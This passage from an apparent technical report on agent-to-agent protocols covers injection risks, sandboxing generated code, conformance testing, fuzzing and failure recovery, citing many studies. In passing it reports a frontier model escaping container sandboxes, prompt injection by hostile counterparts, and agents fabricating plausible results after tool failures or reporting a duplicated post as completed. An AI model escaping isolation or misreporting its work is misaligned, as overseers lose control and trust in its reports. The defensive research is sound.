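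Parameters don't solve every problem with queries. They usually can't stand for a column name, so if the protocol lets Alice choose which column to sort by, Bob's routine has to check her choice against a fixed list. Some servers in Agora's 100-agent trial used MongoDB, which takes queries as structured objects. A sender could give such a server an object containing a search condition where the routine expects a place name, so the routine has to check that the value is text. A correctly parameterised query can also return too much data, so Bob needs a limit on the number of records and a database account that can read only the tables Alice may see.

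### How often model-written code is insecure

Bob's model may know about parameterised queries and still not use them. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 119 short programming tasks, with 100 attempts per task and no mention of security in the prompts. They ran every program on ordinary tests and on an input designed to expose a particular weakness. The newest flagship models produced programs that worked but were insecure in 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of attempts. About 94% of Gemini's programs worked, so roughly three in ten of its working programs were insecure.

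Every task involved an operation where security matters, so these rates would overstate the risk in a routine that just reads three weather fields. They are more relevant to Bob's routine, which receives text from strangers and queries a database with it. Three of the weaknesses could easily occur there:

- Almost all models wrote incoming text to a log without removing line breaks. A sender could use this to forge entries in Bob's log.
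- OpenAI's newest models avoided injection into XPath, a query language for XML documents, but most of the working programs from Google's and DeepSeek's newest flagships did not.
- The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated a search term as a regular expression, a pattern that can take extremely long to match. Earlier models had used a plain text search, which doesn't have this problem.

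The last result shows that upgrading a model can make the code it writes less secure. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise repeating security checks after each model change. For Alice, that would include checking any routine that a new model rewrites.

The choice of library can greatly affect whether code is secure. In one group of tasks, which involved verifying a signed token, 73% of working programs in Go and 71% in C were insecure. Only 4% were insecure in Python, where the library requires the programmer to name an algorithm before decoding a token. Bob's owner could use the same approach by giving the model a database function that accepts only parameterised queries.

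Other studies give different rates because they count different things. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one study in which 45% of samples failed security tests and another that found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of AI-attributed files on GitHub. *Broken by Default* (2026) used formal verification and found that an average of 55.8% of outputs from seven mostly older models were vulnerable. The highest rate was for integer arithmetic, which matters less in Python because its integers don't overflow.

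Tests of complete servers are closer to Bob's situation. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites a benchmark in which attacks succeeded on around half of the generated server programs that worked correctly. It also cites a test of coding agents in which most working solutions were insecure, even when the request included hints about the vulnerability. Relying on an instruction such as "write secure code" therefore seems unwise.

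### Restricting what a routine can reach

Neither Marro and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues describe running agent-generated routines in a sandbox, a restricted environment for untrusted code. In the Agent Network Protocol, agents even deploy their code before they test it together.

The weather negotiation makes restrictions fairly easy, though. Alice's opening message proposed that each implementation should receive a string and return a string, with delivery handled elsewhere. Her parser therefore needs no files, passwords or network connection. Her owner can enforce this as follows:

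1. **Isolate the routine.** A separate process protects the agent's memory, but it often has the same access to files as the agent. AG2's *Code Execution*, the documentation of an agent framework, describes a tool that runs code this way and warns that model-written code puts the host machine at risk. WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs, is stricter, because code can reach the outside only through functions that the host provides.
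2. **Start with no permissions.** DSPy, a programming framework for language models, runs Python inside WebAssembly without access to the host's files, network or environment variables, which often hold passwords. The owner can then allow specific paths, variables and network access.
3. **Limit time and memory.** No program can recognise every endless loop in advance, so the host should stop a parser after, say, one second or 50 MB. This turns a hang into a loud failure. Alice also needs to limit how many routines she writes for each counterpart, to avoid the overload that *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* warns about.
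4. **Fix the list of libraries.** Google Cloud's *Code Execution* offers a set list and doesn't let users install others, so a protocol document can't bring in a package. By contrast, the browser-based method in NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* can install packages from Python's public index.
5. **Provide narrow functions.** Bob's routine does need data. In the example for Agora Protocol's Python library, the receiver gets one function, `weather_db(city)`, which returns the temperature and precipitation. A routine that can call only this function can't read the rest of the database, provided the function itself uses a safe query.
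6. **Review the code before its first use.** Software can list what the routine imports, and a weather parser that imports a networking library deserves a closer look. The owner should store the hash of the approved code and require a new review if it changes.

A model reviewing another agent's code catches some problems more reliably than others. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites tests in which agents refused risky system operations more readily than subtly faulty code. Such a reviewer might catch a command that deletes files but miss a query built by joining text. A person can miss the query too, but a simple rule against building queries this way would catch many of these cases.

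Agora also lets routines call other routines. If a harmless-looking parser can call Alice's payment routine, it can spend money, so each call needs its own permission check. For sensitive actions, Chang and colleagues propose a separate signing key that an agent can use only after its owner confirms the request, for example with a fingerprint. This works only if the generated code cannot access the key.

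A sandbox doesn't check whether the routine's answer is right. It would let through a temperature in Fahrenheit when the receiver expects Celsius, or text that causes an injection when another program pastes it into a query.

### How well isolation holds

Many developers run generated code in containers, which separate programs but let them share the host's operating-system kernel. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) found that a frontier model could break out of every container setup in their benchmark, though each had a planted weakness. They recommend treating plain Docker, the most familiar container system, as insufficient by default. They also cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as a minimum, with a container inside it.

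This result is weak evidence about how often a properly configured container would fail, and the tested model was actively trying to escape. Alice's routine is a fixed piece of code that her own model wrote, so a well-configured container would probably stop most accidents. Code from Bob is more dangerous because he can prepare an attack in advance. Alice has little reason to accept it, since her own model can easily write the routine.

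It is less clear how well stronger sandboxes would hold up against capable agents. According to *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), comparable tests don't yet cover gVisor, which puts an extra layer between a program and the kernel, or Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines. Their designs still give good reason to expect better protection.

Owners can at least check their own settings. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes a test suite that checks an environment for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends several layers of protection: filters on calls to the operating system, a read-only file system, filters on outgoing traffic, and limits on processor time and memory. If one layer fails, the others may still contain the damage. For example, if a routine gets a password,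 the filters on outgoing traffic may still stop it from sending the password out.

### Formats that cannot express a program

Alice and Bob could avoid much of this by having their models write a declarative description instead of code. A declarative format states how the data correspond and leaves the steps to a fixed program. Bob's model might write this line for the temperature:

`{"field": "temperature", "source": "temp_f", "convert": "F to C"}`

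A program that engineers write and test once would read the `temp_f` column, convert the value and put it in the reply. As in language-theoretic security, the safety comes from keeping the language simple. The description can choose only from a list of permitted columns and conversions. It cannot express a loop, a file operation or a network call, so a hostile document can at most produce a bad mapping.

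A bad mapping can still do harm, for example by using the wrong unit or copying a customer's name into a request. But a person can check five lines of mapping much faster than a page of code. Software can also compare the descriptions that two models write, field by field. Programs are harder to compare because two of them can look completely different and do the same thing.

Declarative formats can gain risky features as they grow. Marro and colleagues designed Agora to support JSON Schema, which can restrict text with regular expressions. A malicious schema could include a pattern that takes an extremely long time to match. Some programs that process schemas also download other schemas that a document refers to, which brings back network access. Alice's owner would need to disable both features or use tools that handle them safely.

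### What each restriction costs

| Approach | What Alice gives up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A generated routine with the agent's full permissions | nothing | anything the agent itself could do |
| A generated routine in a sandbox without network access | tasks that need outside services halfway through | wrong values, unsafe output, flaws in the sandbox |
| A declarative description | loops and most multi-step logic | wrong mappings, faults in the program that applies them |
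| A model without tools that reads each message | the savings from routines | misreadings, prompt injection that alters values |

For the weather protocol, a declarative description can do almost everything code can, since the only calculation is a unit conversion. It would also prevent nearly all the harm that code could do on Alice's machine. Once someone has built the program that applies the descriptions, writing a general-purpose routine seems hard to justify here.

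For more complicated tasks, a sandboxed routine is probably a better choice than a declarative format. A hotel, for example, might charge different cancellation fees depending on the date, the room and the number of nights, and return its results over several pages. A declarative format could add a feature for each of these, but it would gradually become a programming language with fewer tools for finding mistakes. The routine would make payments through a separate function that checks the amount and requires the owner's approval for anything above a limit.

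## How much testing before use can catch

A sandbox can't catch a wrong answer, so testing has to. In the Agent Network Protocol's joint test, the two agents negotiate the test data, but Chang and colleagues don't say who decides the correct reply to a test request. If Bob decides, he will probably run his own routine and send Alice the result. The expected answer is then 11 because Bob's routine returned 11, and Alice's routine passes by reading 11, though neither agent has checked whether 11 is right.

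### Where the expected answers come from

Testers call the source of correct answers an oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding a reliable one the oracle problem. They don't need an oracle to recognise a crash as a fault, because any crash is one. Zheng and colleagues point out that many parser bugs don't cause a crash, so a tester can recognise them only by knowing what the parser should have done.

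The easiest oracle for Alice to use is the model that wrote her routine, but it is a poor one. If the model's code treats "temperature" as the daily mean, its tests will probably expect the mean too. The routine will then pass them even if that interpretation is wrong, and a hundred more tests from the same model would add little.

| Source of the expected answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Bob's routine | any error in it becomes the expected answer |
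| The model that wrote Alice's routine | repeats its own misreading |
| A model from another vendor | may share the misreading |
| The example in the protocol document | covers a single day |
| Alice's owner | takes a person's time |
| An established forecast service | two honest forecasts can differ by a few degrees |

The test data must also give a different result for each possible meaning. Suppose the agents invent a day in London with readings of 7°C at 6 a.m., 13°C at noon, 15°C at 3 p.m. and 9°C at 9 p.m. The mean is 11, the midday value is 13 and the high is 15. Bob loads the readings into a test copy of his database, and his reply shows which meaning his routine uses. A day that stays at 11°C would pass under all three meanings. A test that starts from a finished reply of 11 would also pass under all three, because it skips Bob's calculation.

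Somebody still has to decide that Alice's customers want 15, but the question now comes up before any customer gets a wrong forecast. Bob can't run the test if his supplier sends him one figure per day, because he has no readings to replace. He must instead ask the supplier how it calculates the figure. And if Bob is hostile, he can recognise the test data and behave differently afterwards.

### Conformance tests

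A conformance test checks that an implementation follows its specification. The simplest kind runs the program on an example and compares the output with the expected result. Given the New York example in the weather protocol, Alice's routine should extract exactly 22.5 degrees and 5.0 mm. This test would catch a misspelt field name or a parser that accepts only whole numbers, but it would miss a fault that affects only temperatures below zero. The compulsory examples in Emilov's DelftClaw did catch faulty programs.

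The Model Context Protocol has a larger set of tests, an official conformance suite that became available on 23 January 2026, according to the protocol's *SDK Tiering System*. Its *SDK Tiers* requires a development kit to pass 100% of the tests for the top tier and 80% for the next, excluding tests of experimental features and any test under dispute. The disputed tests probably include some where the specification's wording is ambiguous, so a perfect score is weakest as evidence where two readers are most likely to interpret the wording differently.

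In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the official Python and TypeScript kits with the specification. They used ordinary code to check each constraint in the protocol's schema against the kits' data models, and a language model to look for rules in the specification's prose that the kits didn't enforce. They then checked each suspected gap against the full source code and built test cases for it. They confirmed 13 gaps in the Python kit and 19 in the TypeScript kit. For example, one field must lie between 0 and 1, but the Python kit accepted 1001.

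The same versions of the kits had passed all 42 applicable checks in the official suite. Another company's suite graded them 96 and 94. Neither suite exposed any of the 32 gaps.

Sun and colleagues explain that these suites send messages to a running program from outside, and the client software that builds the messages may refuse to build an invalid one. Alice will have the same problem if she uses her own routine to produce test requests for Bob, because it may refuse to write a malformed date. She should write those requests as raw text so that she can see how he handles one.

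Gaps like this make it into systems already in use. With permission, the researchers also sent two malformed web addresses to public servers. All 32 servers that completed the opening handshake accepted both addresses.

A format with five fields has far fewer rules to overlook than the Model Context Protocol, which is large and fixed, but for both, a pass rate covers only the rules that somebody wrote a test for. A Model Context Protocol proposal would require a file that links every "MUST" and "SHOULD" in a protocol change to a test or a recorded exception. For the weather protocol, such a file would take about a dozen lines, and Alice's model could write it during the negotiation.

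### Encoding a value and decoding it again

Some tests need no expected answers. In a round-trip check, one function E encodes a value as a message, another function D decodes the message, and the result should equal the original:

D(E(v)) = v

Alice's model can write both functions for the weather reply and run them on thousands of invented forecasts with very little compute. A mismatch between the original and what comes back shows that information was lost. For example, a temperature of 22.5 may come back as 22, a place name may lose its apostrophe, or the last digit of a large booking number may change.

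The check misses any error that the decoder undoes. Suppose the encoder wrongly converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and the decoder converts it back. A temperature of 11 becomes 51.8 in the message and returns as 11. More generally, if the encoder applies a wrong but reversible change w and the decoder applies its inverse, then

D(E(v)) = w⁻¹(w(v)) = v

for every value, so running more values doesn't help. This is quite likely when one model writes both functions, since it will base both on the same reading of the document.

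Alice and Bob can do better by having Alice decode what Bob encoded. If only Alice's functions use Fahrenheit, her decoder turns an 11 in Bob's message into about −12, and the test fails. If both agents' functions use Fahrenheit, even this test passes.

A round trip also cannot test what the number represents, because the value v is already a mean or a high when the encoder receives it. And it does not test how the decoder handles a missing field or a fifth weather condition, because the encoder produces only messages that its own rules allow.

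Running the check backwards, from message to value and back to message, is stricter than necessary. JSON allows different spacing and field order, so the new text can differ from the original even when nothing is wrong. Alice should compare the decoded values instead.

### Running two routines on the same messages

Differential testing runs two or more programs that should behave alike on the same input and looks for differences. Kallus and colleagues found their web-server bugs this way. Alice can run two versions of her routine on the same replies, and she will notice if one treats a missing precipitation figure as zero and the other raises an error.

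Zheng and colleagues note that differential testing, which compares programs with each other, assumes at least one of them is right. A comparison on three network protocols gives some idea of how many bugs the method can miss as a result. Their tool ParCleanse, which tests parsers against the written standard, found 33 bugs, while a differential tool called ParDiff found four. They attribute the difference partly to bugs that both compared programs contained. Shared bugs don't account for the whole gap, because ParDiff also stops following a path after the first mismatch.

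When two programs disagree, somebody has to find out which one is wrong, if either is, and this takes more work than producing the disagreements. In *CornerCase*, 630 mail-protocol tests produced 526 disagreements among five servers. A language model scored and grouped them, which left 54 for people to inspect, and the final list contained eight bugs. When the format is negotiated, disagreements that its text permits are also worth keeping, because they point to sentences that the agents can still rewrite.

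Language models can also write inputs on which programs are likely to differ. Rao, Ramananandro and colleagues (2024), in *DIFFSPEC*, tried this early, using versions of GPT-4. Their main target was eBPF, a system for running small programs inside an operating system's kernel, which has several independent implementations. For each instruction in the eBPF standard, the method worked as follows:

1. The model extracted the rules for the instruction from the standard.
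2. It found the matching code in the implementations and listed the differences.
3. It sorted past bug reports into categories, such as errors in shifting a number by zero places.
4. It described tests in English for each combination of a code difference and a bug category.
5. It turned each description into a program, which the researchers ran on three implementations.

This produced 1,901 tests on which the implementations gave different results. The researchers examined 200 of them by hand and found four bugs, which the maintainers confirmed. In one, a program that should have returned zero returned an address from the Linux kernel's memory. On a second system, WebAssembly, 299 such tests revealed two bugs, which have since been fixed.

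Alice could use only part of this method because she can't see Bob's code. Given only the standard and a few example tests, most versions of the method found fewer than 40 differentiating tests. Adding the bug categories alone raised the count to 271, and adding the code differences alone raised it to 200. The bug categories are available to anyone, and for the weather protocol they would include duplicate fields, numbers sent as text, null values and dates near the end of a month.

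### Random messages from a grammar

Fuzzing feeds a program many generated inputs, including malformed ones. Completely random text would nearly always fail at the first character, so testers often generate messages from a grammar, a set of rules for their form. A small grammar for the weather request could look like this:

```
request = { "date": date, "location": place }
date    = year "-" month "-" day
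month   = "01" to "12"
day     = "01" to "31"
place   = any text
```

Almost 2% of the dates this grammar generates don't exist, such as 31 February 2024. Bob's routine might crash on that date, reject it, or send the forecast for 2 March. Because place names are unrestricted, the generator would also produce names with apostrophes, empty names and names a million characters long. It can also create malformed requests by deleting a bracket or repeating a field.

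Fuzzing is good at finding crashes and endless loops, which testers can detect without knowing the right output. On its own, it would miss a forecast of 52°C for London, because the routine runs normally. To catch that error, testers would have to pair fuzzing with a range check, a second routine or some other way of checking the output.

Rao and colleagues ran a grammar-based fuzzer on their three implementations for about 12 hours, as long as their own method had taken. It generated about 200,000 syntactically correct programs that were far more varied than the model's tests, but only four produced different results on different implementations.

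### How many random tests it takes

Suppose a routine fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs at random and has a perfect oracle. The chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p when p is small.

| Failures per million inputs | Chance that 200 tests reveal the fault | Tests needed for 95% |
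|---|---|---|
| 10,469 | 88% | about 285 |
| 387 | 7% | about 7,700 |
| 173 | 3% | about 17,300 |
| 10 | 0.2% | about 300,000 |

Ron and colleagues tested coding agents' programs, and the first three rates are for the worst program, the average of all the programs, and the average without the worst. Passing 200 random tests was weak evidence that those programs were correct, because even the worst had about a 12% chance of passing them all.

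Running a weather routine 7,700 times takes little computing and no model calls. Finding 7,700 correct answers to check the results against is harder. Ron and colleagues had a trusted program to compare with, but Alice has at best a round-trip check or a second routine, neither of which catches a mistake made the same way on both sides.

The calculation also assumes that real messages resemble the test messages. If the generator picks towns evenly from a list of thousands, King's Lynn, whose apostrophe triggers the fault, will rarely come up, but a company that runs tours there would hit the fault on every request.

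### Tests that start from the text

A tester who suspects where a fault lies can find it with far fewer tests than random testing needs. Suppose Bob's routine rejects 29 February, which is one day in 1,461. A tester who suspects leap days can find the fault with one test. Two hundred random dates have a 13% chance of including 29 February, and raising that to 95% takes about 4,400 dates.

Language models are useful here because they can read a specification and list the places where a routine is likely to go wrong. ParCleanse, a tool by Zheng and colleagues, does this for network protocols. It splits the standard into sections and has GPT-4o translate each one into a formal description of fields and constraints. A conventional solver then produces one message that satisfies every constraint and others that each break exactly one. If a message broke two constraints and the parser rejected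 it, the tester couldn't tell which one the parser had enforced.

For the weather protocol, the New York example could be the valid message. One invalid version would omit the temperature, another would send it as text, and a third would give the weather as "foggy". Alice's routine should accept the valid message and reject the other three.

ParCleanse found 90 mismatches between its formal descriptions of nine protocols and the parsers for them. The descriptions could also be wrong, so the tool gave the model the relevant passage of the standard to determine which side was at fault. The model attributed 79 mismatches to the parsers, three of them incorrectly, and 11 to the descriptions, all correctly. The 76 mismatches correctly attributed to the parsers came from 69 distinct bugs.

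When the researchers gave the model the whole standard instead of the relevant passage, it never flagged its own description as wrong. When they generated tests from the whole format at once and skipped tracing each mismatch to its passage, they found four bugs instead of 69. About one mismatch in eight was an error in the test, so if one of Alice's tests fails, her model should reread the specific sentence the test is based on before changing the routine.

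ParCleanse can test only the constraints it extracts. It extracted 82% of the constraints on a single field but 44% of those that relate several fields. The weather protocol has few constraints of the second type, but a booking protocol might require the departure date to be later than the arrival date, or the total to match the price per night.

*CornerCase* needs no formal description. Its model copies each sentence that restricts the messages, word for word, and writes tests just inside and just outside the limit. For example, the mail standard requires servers to accept mail for "postmaster" without a domain, so one test uses that name and another uses "postmaste". The tool runs each test on several programs and looks for differences. Tests of 38 implementations of five protocols led to 42 bug reports. Developers had acknowledged 26 of the bugs and fixed 18 of those.

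The paper credits its step-by-step approach because asking the model for all the tests in a single request exposed far fewer disagreements. For web addresses, the full method found 297 disagreements and the single request found 13. But the full method also wrote 757 tests and the single request only 27, so a smaller share of the full method's tests exposed a disagreement (39% against 48%). For mail, the shares were about equal. Going through the text sentence by sentence seems to help mainly by making the model write enough tests to cover it.

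Neither approach does well with rules that a text implies but doesn't state. *CornerCase* gives the example of Heartbleed, a bug in which a program accepted the length stated in a message without checking it and sent back private data from memory. The weather protocol doesn't state that precipitation can't be negative, so nothing would lead a tool that works through its sentences to try −5 mm.

If the document doesn't cover a case, a test of that case has no correct answer, but it can still show what each program does, as the tests by Dang and colleagues did for 5G software. Alice could request forecasts for a town that doesn't exist and for a date ten years ahead, and see what Bob returns. If Bob sends zeros, the agents can add a rule for missing forecasts and adopt the corrected document under a new hash. They should do this before either writes its final routine, because each correction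 means new code and another round of tests.

### What testing does to the savings

If running the routines costs almost nothing, the weather agreement pays for itself once the number of uses exceeds

setup cost / 0.020

An exchange in English costs $0.020 on average. Without testing, setup costs $0.043, so the negotiated format starts saving money on the third use (0.043 / 0.020 = 2.15). If testing adds $0.10 in model calls, an assumed figure more than twice the original setup cost, savings begin with the eighth use (0.143 / 0.020 = 7.15).

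A busy forecast service would reach eight uses within minutes. A pair that exchanges one forecast a month would need eight months, and by then Bob's supplier may have changed its data.

For most other pairs, the harm an undetected error could do matters more than the break-even point. If we also assume that the tests catch a serious fault in one agreement out of 20, each fault caught costs $2. That is worth paying to prevent a season of wrong rain warnings, and even more so for a protocol that handles payments.

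Agents could also share the cost of the tests, as they do with protocol documents. If ten agents used the same set, each would pay one cent and the break-even point would return to the third use. They would have to store the tests separately or include them in the document from the start, since adding them later would change its hash. Shared tests would also spread their author's mistakes. If the author mistakenly expected the daily mean instead of the high, every routine that passed would report the mean, and a correct routine would fail.

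## Do agents notice a failure and recover from it?

A fault that gets past the tests will reach Alice's customers unless one of the agents notices it. Marro and colleagues provide a fallback to English when a routine fails, but it only helps if a program or a model receives a signal that the failure has happened.

### A loud and a silent failure under Agora's rules

Suppose a customer has booked a tour in King's Lynn, and the apostrophe breaks Bob's database query, so his routine stops with an error. His model can then take over and send the forecast in the agreed format. Without this backup, Bob returns the status "failure", and Alice's model can ask again in English. The specification doesn't include this retry, so her programmer has to build it in.

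The Fahrenheit error is the one the agents don't notice. Bob's routine runs normally, so he returns "success" with a temperature of 52, and neither agent has any reason to fall back to English.

If the protocol document covers an error, Bob must report it with the status "success". The rule makes some sense, since code can handle an expected error without calling a model. But this means Alice's routine has to check the body for an error before it reads anything else.

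Even when the fallback starts, the model may not recover. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. The system had 4,286 unit tests, but at least 28 times an error never reached a person in a form they could act on. In the most dangerous cases, a language model turned the error into plausible content and delivered it to the user. Bob's model could likewise respond to a broken database by inventing typical September weather. Wu studied a single system, so the counts don't show how common such failures are.

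### How often models notice

Models miss many silent faults even when they read every result. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models multi-step tasks, such as booking travel, and inserted one fault into a tool's results. The agents treated the result as a problem at these rates:

| What the tool returned | Treated as a problem |
|---|---|
| A timeout error | 91.6% |
| An error saying the tool was unavailable | 91.2% |
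| An error rejecting a renamed argument | 91.2% |
| A plausible but wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

The agents also reported a problem in about a quarter of the cases where the call had worked, so part of the 58.8% may be general suspicion. The corrupted numbers were off by 20 to 60%. Sending a daily mean of 11°C in place of a high of 15°C is an error of 27%, which is within that range. Sending 52 in place of 11 is a much larger error and should be easier to spot.

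Asking the agent to check each result didn't help the one pair of models tested this way, which detected 60.6% of wrong values without the request and 59.6% with it. Reasoning models detected faults at a rate 9.3 percentage points lower than ordinary models from the same family, although they changed their next action more often. All six models are well behind current frontier models.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied what agents do after a tool fails. Across 2,100 runs with four models, the agents' responses depended heavily on the kind of fault. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. In one, the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it received only half the rows and added those up. When a tool denied access, 15.3% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer,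 and in 78.1% the agent admitted that it had no result.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the fault matters more than the model, though by their own measure the fault explains only about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4%. Still, the result suggests a useful rule for a protocol document. If Bob lacks the precipitation figure, he should send an explicit error instead of a partial forecast, which is easier to mistake for a complete one.

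### Four ways to repair a failure

Once Alice knows that something is wrong, she has four options. The costs below come from the 2024 weather demonstration.

| Repair | When it helps | Cost in model calls | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the same routine | a brief outage | almost none | repeating an action that already worked |
| Ask for clarification in English | an unclear request or value | about $0.020 per exchange | the model reads hostile text |
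| Renegotiate the format | a format that keeps failing | about $0.043, plus tests | endless negotiation, or the same ambiguity again |
| Abandon the request | no reliable answer is available | none | the customer gets no forecast |

**Retrying.** A retry won't fix the Fahrenheit error, since Bob's routine will send 52 again. Retrying can also waste calls when the error is loud. After a fault, Kraishan's agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5 to 22.2% of trials, mostly with changed arguments. The renamed argument added an average of 1.85 steps, but the agents recovered fairly well. They reached the same final state as a fault-free run in 59.2% of trials, close to the 63.3% rate at which two fault-free runs matched each other. This suggests that agents can repair loud failures. However, each fault occurred only once, whereas a field that Bob renames permanently would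 break every retry.

Agora's 2024 specification describes one request and one reply, so the receiving agent has no defined way to reply with a clarifying question. For the 100-agent demonstration, Marro and colleagues added a simple protocol for longer conversations in English, but they left open whether it should become part of the standard.

*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* measures how many model calls clarification takes. When Claude Sonnet could choose to ask in English, it used 2.93 calls per booking with a missing detail, against 1.00 when the software sent a structured query based on a schema. It also asked needlessly, using 1.96 calls on bookings where nothing was missing. On open-domain questions with several readings, it used only 1.10 calls, so it rarely asked even though it should have. The schema version used 2.00 calls on those questions and was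 more accurate. These figures don't include the work of answering, which Bob's model would do in Agora.

**Renegotiation.** Each new agreement requires a new document and new routines. If the agents renegotiate after every failure, each new format has to work for at least three uses to be cheaper than English. Agora doesn't limit the number of negotiation rounds or new agreements. Alice could set her own limits, such as three rounds per negotiation and one new agreement a week, and use English once she reaches either one. Liquid Interfaces has a similar limit on rounds.

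A hostile counterpart can force these repairs. Servers are more exposed than clients because anyone can send them requests. If each malformed request makes Bob's model read the text, 10,000 of them could cost him up to $200, while the attacker needs only a short script. Each request is also another chance for prompt injection. Agora has no defence against this because its design assumes cooperative agents, as *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* points out. Bob can cap fallbacks per counterpart and answer "rejected" after that. An attacker with many identities could get around the cap, so Bob also needs an overall limit.

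**Abandoning the request** is often the safest choice for a forecast, provided the customer learns that none is available. But models tend to give an answer anyway. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) warned agents that a count had failed a consistency check, and 70.1% of the answers were still wrong. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", the share of wrong answers fell to 18.2%, with a range of 0 to 59% across seven models.

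### When the first attempt half succeeded

Asking for a forecast twice does no harm, but placing an order twice can. In the food-delivery chain from Agora's 100-agent demonstration, suppose Alice orders a £14 pizza for a customer:

1. The restaurant's routine charges the card and sends the order to the kitchen.
2. It asks the delivery service for a driver.
3. The delivery service assigns one, but its reply gets lost, and the restaurant's routine stops with an error.
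4. The restaurant returns "failure" to Alice.
5. Alice's model repeats the order in English, and the restaurant's model accepts it.

Alice retries the order after receiving "failure", so the customer pays £28 and two drivers arrive with two pizzas. That message doesn't show how far the first order got, and Agora's three message fields don't include an order number, so the restaurant can't tell a retry from a second order.

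Current models make this mistake too. In a case from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a LinkedIn post and got a timeout. It checked the account's recent posts and then published again. The first attempt went through late, so the post appeared twice, and the agent reported the task as completed. In another case, GPT-5.4 mini assumed from a server error that an email hadn't gone out, so it sent a duplicate. The first case shows that checking before a retry isn't always enough, but neither case shows how often duplicates occur.

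An idempotency key solves much of this problem. An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The sender attaches a key to the action and reuses it on every retry. The receiver stores the key with the result and, if the key arrives again, returns that result without repeating the action. When Claude Opus 5.5 attached a key to a Mastodon post, a blind retry after a timeout left exactly one post.

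*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the action itself:

k = hash(agent, action type, payload, time period)

The time period lets a customer order the same pizza again next week. But two genuine orders in the same period get the same key, and a retry just after the period ends gets a new one. With negotiated formats, the key also changes when Alice falls back from JSON to English, because the payload is different, so the restaurant treats her retry as a new order. She should generate one random key per order and include it in both formats. The protocol document should define a field for the key and specify how long the receiver remembers it. The restaurant also needs a key for its own request to the delivery service, or retrying that request could send a second driver.

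If the receiver doesn't support keys, *Verified Tool Calls* retries an action only after confirming that it hasn't already succeeded. This still leaves a short window when duplicates can occur, as the LinkedIn case shows.

Rollback means undoing the completed steps when a later one fails. A single database can usually cancel a group of changes as if they had never happened, but separate agents have to reverse each step with another action, such as refunding the card or cancelling the driver. Cooking a pizza can't be reversed, so the restaurant should start only after it has placed a hold on the money and reserved the driver. A cancellation can get lost like any other message, so it needs its own key and retries.

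### What ProtocolBench measured

*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests how four protocols cope when agents crash. The protocols are Agent2Agent (A2A), IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and Agora. Eight agents form a ring, and each holds a question and a random piece of text. An agent's question travels around the ring until it reaches an agent with the matching text or has made eight hops. Every two minutes, the test kills three agents, which try to reconnect after two seconds. Messages skip them in the meantime.

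| Protocol | Questions answered before the crash | After recovery | Share retained | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | 14.74% | 14.57% | 98.9% | 8.00 s |
| ACP | 14.76% | 13.64% | 92.4% | 8.05 s |
| ANP | 14.88% | 12.94% | 87.0% | 8.00 s |
| Agora | 14.91% | 12.12% | 81.3% | 8.00 s |

Du and colleagues attribute A2A's lead to connections that store almost no state and to retries that are safe to repeat. But even before a crash, the agents answered only about 15% of questions by a deliberately generous standard. Du and colleagues say the test measures whether communication continues, not whether answers are correct.

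The differences between protocols may also partly reflect the test setup. In a separate run, software that chooses a protocol for each task picked A2A for this test. A2A recovered in 6.55 seconds and retained 94.1%, noticeably different from its results in the other run. The paper's two versions also describe retries differently. In the earlier version, *Which LLM MultiAgent Protocol to Choose?*, Du, Su and colleagues say they turned off each protocol's own retries and handled recovery in a shared layer. The later version says each protocol kept its own retries, yet it reports identical figures. If the earlier description is right, the protocols' own retry rules can't explain A2A's lead.

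In a separate test with 1,000 questions, ACP and A2A averaged about 9.7 seconds per response and never took longer than 15.2. ANP averaged 11.4 seconds, with a maximum of 50.1, and Agora averaged 13.1, with a maximum of 28.2. A client that times out after 20 seconds would therefore sometimes retry an ANP or Agora request that was still in progress, which can cause duplicate orders.

The crash test removes whole agents but never corrupts a message, so it covers only obvious failures. It doesn't show whether an Agora agent would notice a temperature mistakenly sent in Fahrenheit.

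### Monitoring a format in use

Alice can also check replies after she has started relying on the format. The closest tests of this involve ordinary tool calls. Dip and colleagues found silent failures in 11 of 15 public research services. Many ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for everything, in one case 691 times too large. The reply looks normal, so their program, SilentGuard, sends extra queries whose answers must add up. For conditions A and B, a correct service must satisfy

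N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

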